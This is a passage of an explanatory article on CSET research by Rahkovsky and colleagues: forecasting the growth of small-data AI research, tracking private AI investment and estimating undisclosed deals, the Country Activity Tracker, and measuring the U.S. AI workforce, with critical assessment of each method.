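| Artificial data | Creates new examples from existing data or models | 4 | 1,433 |
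| Bayesian methods | Build in what experts already know about the problem | 78 | 32,247 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns by trial and error, often in a simulation | 43 | 27,137 |

For example, someone with only a few photographs of each rare bird could first train a program on millions of general images and then on the birds. The authors admitted that reinforcement learning is an odd fit for the label "small data", since it often uses enormous amounts. They included it because the system generates the data itself during training.

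To find the research, they looked for clusters in which at least 10% of the articles contained a phrase such as "few-shot learning" or "synthetic data". They then checked each cluster's leading articles and phrases and dropped 91 clusters that were clearly about something else, leaving 150. "Active learning", for instance, is also a teaching method, and psychologists study reinforcement learning in animals and people.

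Every article in a chosen cluster counted towards its category, even if it never mentioned the approach. The Bayesian category is the loosest. On average, only 41% of the articles in its clusters were about AI, and the authors warned that some of them probably relied on large datasets.

Transfer learning grew the most consistently of the five approaches, with the highest growth in all but two years between 2011 and 2020. It was also the only one to grow faster than AI research as a whole in the model's forecast. The brief reports the forecast as a "future growth index", which is 100,000 divided by the average rank of a category's clusters. Transfer-learning clusters had an average rank of 3,761 out of about 55,000, giving an index of 26.6, which is easy to misread as a growth rate. An average rank of 3,761 is very high, but it is outside the top 2,000 that counted as extreme growth in the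 journal article.

China published the most on transfer learning and data labelling, and the United States published the most on the other three. The United States led in age-adjusted citations in all five. The brief also forecast that China would pull further ahead in transfer learning, but this conclusion is weaker than it sounds because the authors did not forecast any country's own output. They gave each country the average rank of the clusters in which it published. A high score for China shows that its researchers were working in clusters predicted to grow, possibly because of work done elsewhere.

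The funding data covered only 20 to 30% of the articles. Worldwide, governments funded a larger share of small-data research than of AI research in general, but the U.S. government funded a smaller share and American companies a larger one. Chahal and colleagues suggested "tentatively" that transfer learning might deserve more U.S. government money, and the evidence supports no stronger claim. If companies were already paying for the work, extra public money might have added little.

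The authors argued more broadly to policymakers that government agencies can benefit from AI without first digitising, cleaning and labelling all their records. They also hoped small-data methods would reduce the incentive to collect personal data and help smaller organisations compete.

Developments up to 2026 support the technical part of this argument quite well. Developers train large language models on vast amounts of mostly unlabelled text, and others then adapt these models to new tasks with few or no labelled examples. This is close to what the brief calls transfer learning. Reinforcement learning and artificial data are also now standard parts of the process. CSET's own ETO, for example, uses a ready-made language model to compare article texts and another, from Google, to write titles for the clusters.

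The hopes about competition and privacy have held up less well. Big data is still essential, but a model's developer now has to collect it instead of the user. A small agency can do much more with the data it has, while building a leading model takes more data and computing power than almost any organisation can afford. A note in the brief partly anticipated this, warning that computing power and scarce expertise could still hold smaller organisations back. Developers also gather text from the web in bulk, including text about individuals, so the incentive to collect personal data remains. The leading models learn largely from public text and code, which supports the doubt the brief raised about whether China's large population gives it an automatic lead.

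### The model that replaced it

CSET kept looking for better predictors after 2021. Boyack and Klavans (2022) released 81 indicators for 20,747 clusters in *Data for "An Improved Practical Approach to Forecasting Exceptional Growth in Research"*, from work they did under contract for CSET. The Map of Science still started with the four-predictor model.

ETO has replaced that model with a neural network that uses 141 features of each cluster, including its age, its past output and the number of international collaborations. ETO first tried to improve the older type of model by removing predictors that were not statistically significant. That would have kept the forecasts easy to explain, but the neural network predicted much better. The definition of extreme growth is the same, and the new model flags about 8% of clusters, according to ETO's current documentation. One flagged cluster is about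 robots controlled by models that process both images and language, and another is about AI agents in space exploration.

ETO trained the network on forecasts for 2015 to 2022, using 80% of the clusters and keeping 20% for testing. This tests the model on unseen clusters but not on unseen years, because both groups cover the same period. If a boom in one technology made many clusters grow at once, the network could have learned about the boom from the training clusters and then appeared to predict it in the others.

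This test may have another flaw. ETO appears to have used the current clusters, which CSET last drew in 2025. If so, articles published after a forecast date helped define the clusters whose growth the model was supposed to predict. Klavans and colleagues warned about such leaks in 2020 and placed more trust in forecasts made after a map was complete. The forecasts based on the July 2026 data are of that kind. They cover 2026 to 2028, so they can't be fully checked until 2029. Outsiders can examine the method before then because ETO has published the code and the list of features.

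## Measuring AI companies, investment, workers and national activity

Research papers provide little information about companies that don't publish, so at CSET Rahkovsky also helped measure AI companies, investment in them and the people who do AI work. These measurements depend on definitions. For example, a bank with a chatbot, a start-up that sells chatbots and a laboratory that trains language models could each count as an AI company.

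Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky (2020), in *Identifying AI-Related Companies*, showed how much a company's AI ranking depends on the measure used. They took 164 companies that had each hired at least two recent graduates of leading American PhD programmes in AI, a cut-off they called somewhat arbitrary. They ranked the companies by these hires, AI papers, papers at leading conferences, and AI patent families (groups of filings for the same invention). IBM came first in patents, with 9,047 families, but 30th in conference papers. Facebook came second in hiring and 21st in patents. Arnold, Gelles and Rahkovsky suggested conference papers for readers interested in early research and patents for those interested in commercial use. The conference ranking is shaky, though, because the database lacked four of the 13 conferences on their list, including NeurIPS and ICML, two of the most important in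 machine learning.

### Finding AI companies and their investors

In September 2020, CSET published *Tracking AI Investment*, by Zachary Arnold, Rahkovsky and Tina Huang. To add up investment, they counted for-profit businesses that focus on AI and whose shares do not trade on a stock exchange. This definition includes state-owned businesses but leaves out large companies such as Microsoft and Amazon.

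To find these companies, they searched the business descriptions in two commercial databases, Crunchbase and Refinitiv, for AI-related keywords and combinations of keywords. According to *Privately Held AI Companies by Sector* (Mutis, 2020), which used the list, the search found 5,300 companies in January 2020, about 2,600 of them American. The method depends on the wording of each description, so a start-up that adds "AI" to impress investors is included, while one that mentions only its product, such as a tool for reading X-rays, may be missed.

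The report covers equity investment, in which investors buy a share of a company through venture capital, private equity, or mergers and acquisitions. Acquisitions are an awkward fit because buying a company pays its existing owners and may not fund any new work. They also make up a large part of the total, and outside China they may have been worth more than venture capital from 2015 to 2019. Including them makes China's share of world investment much smaller, perhaps partly because China restricts foreign investment.

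### Estimating undisclosed deals

Companies and investors often don't disclose the value of a deal. CSET estimates each missing value using the median for investment rounds at a similar stage in the same country and year, according to the methodology of its *Country Activity Tracker (CAT)*, which cites the 2020 report for this step.

Suppose three comparable rounds raised $4 million, $6 million and $20 million, and a fourth company did not disclose how much it raised. The median of the three known rounds is $6 million, so the fourth round counts as $6 million. The average would have been $10 million because of the one large round.

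The median is a sensible guess for a single deal, but it can give a poor estimate of the total. If three undisclosed rounds were also worth $4 million, $6 million and $20 million, the method would count them as $6 million each, or $18 million, when the true total was $30 million. It can also overestimate, since companies may be less likely to disclose small rounds. If the three were worth $1 million, $2 million and $3 million, the estimate would still be $18 million, three times the true total. Acquisitions are probably the hardest to estimate, because the buyer may be getting a handful of engineers or a billion-dollar business.

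These estimates affect some countries much more than others, as figures in Brookings' *What investment trends reveal about the global AI landscape*, Arnold's article about the report, make clear:

| Country | Disclosed investment, 2019 | Including estimates, 2019 | Deals, 2019 | Growth in disclosed investment since 2015 | Growth in deals since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $25.2 billion | $47.5 billion | 1,412 | 194% | 36% |
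| China | $5.4 billion | $7.2 billion | 297 | 71% | 324% |
| Israel | $3.1 billion | $5.6 billion | 141 | 1,109% | 110% |
| United Kingdom | $1.7 billion | $2.6 billion | 259 | 189% | 82% |
| Japan | $0.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 67 | 1,031% | 347% |

The estimates add 89% to the American total and 32% to the Chinese one. American companies attracted 4.6 times as much investment as Chinese companies in disclosed deals, but 6.6 times as much with the estimates included.

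### What the 2019 figures showed

Private AI companies worldwide attracted nearly $40 billion in disclosed investment in 2019, in more than 3,100 deals. American companies received 64% of the money in about 45% of the deals. The authors had moderate to high confidence that the United States had the largest market. Their confidence seems reasonable, since the missing deals would have to be overwhelmingly Chinese to close the gap.

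They were equally confident in their account of China, where disclosed investment roughly quintupled between 2015 and 2017 and then fell back to "near-2015 levels". The growth rates imply investment of about $3.2 billion in 2015, $16 billion in 2017 and $5.4 billion in 2019, so the 2019 figure is near the 2015 one only in comparison with the peak. The number of Chinese deals more than quadrupled, from about 70 in 2015 to 297 in 2019. Investors were therefore putting less money into each deal, although some of the extra deals may reflect better coverage of China in the databases.

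American officials also worried that Chinese investors were using stakes in American start-ups to obtain technology. Since 2018, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has been able to review foreign stakes that fall short of control, but it rarely does so, according to CSET's *From China to San Francisco*. Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang found that disclosed Chinese investors took part in only 2% of investments in American AI companies in 2019 (about 28 deals), down from 5% in 2016.

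The true share may be higher because the authors could count only investors whose names were public, and they generally assigned each firm to the country of its headquarters. A San Francisco fund would count as American even if most of its money came from China. They had moderate confidence that Chinese investors played a minor role abroad, and only low to moderate confidence that these investors did not favour particular uses of AI. They also warned that individual deals could be cause for concern even if the totals were reassuring.

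They had high confidence in only one finding, that companies attract little private investment for national security products. From 2015 to 2019, American companies focused on military, public safety and government uses received $623 million, or 1% of disclosed investment in American AI companies. In security and biometrics, which includes facial recognition, the United States was barely ahead of China in disclosed deals, with $6.1 billion to $5.6 billion. Adding estimates for undisclosed deals nearly doubles the American total to $11.8 billion and hardly changes the Chinese one, so the size of the American lead depends mostly on deals whose value hasn't been published.

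### Chinese companies the databases missed

CSET worked with Amplyfi, a British machine learning company, to test how many Chinese AI companies a search of business databases would miss. Rahkovsky is one of six authors named on the resulting brief, *Using Machine Learning to Fill Gaps in Chinese AI Market Data* (Arnold, Boisson and colleagues, 2021). The team collected 235,000 Chinese-language documents, mostly from 2017 to 2020. One model picked out the names of organisations, and another looked for sentences that described an organisation's involvement in AI. Together, the models produced about 30,000 names. Chinese speakers checked 3,156 of the more promising ones and found 888 separate companies.

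Crunchbase or PEData, a Chinese database, included 97% of these companies, but only 21% had an AI label or an AI term in their description.

The researchers then checked 40 of the 704 unlabelled companies and found meaningful AI activity at 28 of them. If that rate held for the rest, about 490 of the unlabelled companies were active in AI, and the databases had identified about 27% of the active companies in the sample. But "active in AI" is a broad category that includes a delivery service that uses AI to match couriers with orders and an electronics company that sells a television with voice control. *Tracking AI Investment* was meant to cover companies focused on AI, so there would have been good reason to leave many of these out. The experiment doesn't show that the paper undercounted Chinese investment by anything like three-quarters. Arnold and colleagues also expected similar gaps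 in the data on American companies.

### The Country Activity Tracker

CSET reused much of this method in the Country Activity Tracker, its 2022 tool for comparing countries. ETO credits the concept to Husanjot Chahal, Sara Abdulla, Jennifer Melot and Rahkovsky. It lists Rahkovsky only for the concept, while the other three also worked on the design and Melot did the engineering.

In the 2022 version, a company counted as an AI company if it met any one of three tests:

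- CSET's keyword search picked it out from its description in Crunchbase.
- Crunchbase tagged it as an AI company, based on information from the site's registered users.
- PARAT, CSET's own database of companies, listed at least one AI paper or patent for it.

CSET made the tests broad so that they would work for small countries as well as large ones. As a result, a private carmaker with one AI patent could pass, and all investment in it would then count as AI investment. The tracker now uses two tests, both of which identify companies in Crunchbase, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s *Country AI Activity Metrics*. The test that CSET dropped is therefore probably the PARAT one. ETO closed PARAT in May 2026.

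Some of the tracker's other figures are easy to misread. Its patent data show where inventors first file, and about half of the patent applications filed in the United States come from abroad. Its foreign investment figures count the full value of every deal with at least one investor from a given country, because investors rarely disclose how much they contributed. If a Chinese fund put $1 million into a $100 million round, the tracker would record a $100 million deal with Chinese participation.

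Our World in Data, a website that publishes charts on global problems, now brings the investment data to a wider public. Its *External funding for privately held AI companies* (2026) charts the tracker's data for 2016 to 2025, including the estimates for undisclosed deals, which typically make up around 40% of the total. The site adjusts the figures for inflation with the U.S. consumer price index because no price index exists for AI. The chart therefore shows what else the money could have bought, not how much computing power or research it paid for.

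American AI companies attracted $194 billion in venture capital in 2025, about 75% of the world total, according to the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). That implies a world total of about $259 billion, more than six times CSET's disclosed figure for 2019, even though CSET also counted private equity and acquisitions. Chinese companies received 5%, compared with about 14% in CSET's 2019 data. The OECD figures leave out acquisitions, but that should have raised China's share, so the omission can't explain the fall. On this measure, the American lead that Arnold, Rahkovsky and Huang described has grown.

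The money is also more concentrated. In 2025, deals of more than $100 million made up about 73% of AI investment by value, and deals of more than $1 billion made up roughly half. Our World in Data warns that a few such deals can cause large swings in CSET's totals from year to year.

The tracker's investment series leaves out government funding, loans, and companies' spending on their own research and data centres. It also leaves out investment in publicly listed companies, so it stops counting a start-up's fundraising once the start-up goes public. These gaps make the series a poor guide to a country's total spending on AI. A country where the state or large listed companies do most of the AI work will look weaker than it is, which is a particular problem for comparisons with China.

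### Counting AI workers

CSET published *The U.S. AI Workforce: Labor Market Dynamics* in April 2021 and credited it to Diana Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky in a later brief, *AI and Industry*. They took their definition of the AI workforce from an earlier paper in the same series, by Gehlhaus and Santiago Mutis, which listed 54 occupations whose members worked on AI products or could do so. These occupations included 14 million people in 2018, or about 9% of American workers, according to CSET.

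The 54 occupations include non-technical ones because CSET considered both technical and non-technical workers necessary for safe and effective AI. Murdick explains in *The U.S. AI Workforce* that Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky combined Census survey data on employment with government projections, job advertisements and LinkedIn data. Employment in the 54 occupations grew by 21% from 2015 to 2019, compared with 6% for all American workers, according to TechHQ's *What ‘Great Resignation’?*. The government projected that demand for these occupations would grow twice as fast as demand for all occupations from 2019 to 2029.

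Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky looked at both employment and wages in particular occupations, because employers who cannot find enough workers usually have to offer higher pay. Employment and wages had both grown very strongly for computer and information research scientists, which suggested a shortage, but they did not conclude that the country was short of AI workers in general. They found evidence that existing routes into the job were meeting demand for software developers and data scientists, and they found no notable gap for project managers or user experience designers. According to CSET, they also called for more recognition of routes into AI work that do not require a four-year degree.

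The 14 million figure counts everyone in each occupation it covers, including software developers who never work on AI, so it is closer to the number of people who might be able to help build AI than to the number who do. In April 2026, CSET adopted a narrower definition that covers only jobs that contribute directly to the technical development of AI systems. This definition includes a project manager on a technical AI team but excludes a cloud database administrator.

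Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, used this definition to train a program that recognises AI development jobs from their advertisements. They ran it on 484.6 million American job advertisements from January 2010 to February 2026, then made this calculation for each occupation and added up the results:

AI development workers = share of advertisements that are for AI development × people employed in the occupation

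For example, about 52% of advertisements for data scientists were for AI development, so 100,000 data scientists would add 52,000 to the total. The total was about 519,000 workers in March 2026, or 0.3% of the workforce. The old definition gave nearly 28 million, about 54 times as many.

The new figure is a much better estimate of how many people build AI, but it assumes that advertisements reflect the jobs people already have, which nobody has tested directly for AI. The program also did well in a test, but the test covered only 108 advertisements, 45 of which were for AI development. Such jobs are far rarer among advertisements in general, so the test gives little idea of how many of the 1.6 million advertisements the program picked out were mistakes.

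The 28 million are roughly a sixth of all workers, compared with 9% in the earlier count. Much of the increase probably comes from the switch from Census surveys to a commercial collection of online profiles, so it does not mean that the workforce in the 2021 report has doubled since 2019.

The choice of definition affects policy. In *U.S. AI Workforce*, Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues (2021) used the figure of 14 million to argue that AI workers needed their own education and workforce policy. A policy for 14 million people would have to be mostly general technical training, while one for half a million could focus on specialists. Rahkovsky was not an author of that paper.

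### India and the U.S. military

Rahkovsky's page at CSET also lists *Mapping India's AI Potential* (2021) and a group of reports on American military investment in autonomy and AI. The page doesn't name their authors, so the listing alone doesn't show what Rahkovsky contributed.

The India brief draws on several of CSET's datasets and describes a country with a very large information technology workforce, a thriving research community and a growing technology industry. According to Brookings, investment data from 2020 show that Indian AI companies attracted $486 million in disclosed investment in 2019, almost four times as much as in 2015 but about 2% of the American total.

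The military reports examine the Pentagon's research on AI for uses such as unmanned vehicles, information processing, decision support and targeting. One of their main recommendations is that the Pentagon fund research on trust in teams of people and machines, because soldiers won't use a system they trust too little and may not notice its mistakes if they trust it too much.

### Public statements on AI policy

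Rahkovsky's co-author Arnold discussed the investment report with Sarah Sewall of In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for American intelligence agencies, at an event described in CSET's *Following the Money*. Rahkovsky did not speak there. Gehlhaus, another co-author, wrote about the workforce findings in The Hill, a political newspaper.

In the Brookings article, Arnold told policymakers not to panic about China and to work more closely with allies. Arnold also warned that companies left to themselves might neglect AI safety and fairness, and suggested research subsidies and regulation to address this. These are among the clearest policy views from the investment project, but only Arnold's name is on the article.

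Rahkovsky's page at CSET lists reports and a data tool, but no talks, interviews, opinion pieces or solo articles on AI policy, risk or safety. Rahkovsky may have spoken or written about these subjects elsewhere. The recommendations in Rahkovsky's co-written reports, such as wider recognition of routes into AI work without a degree, are joint positions that don't distinguish Rahkovsky's opinions from the co-authors'.
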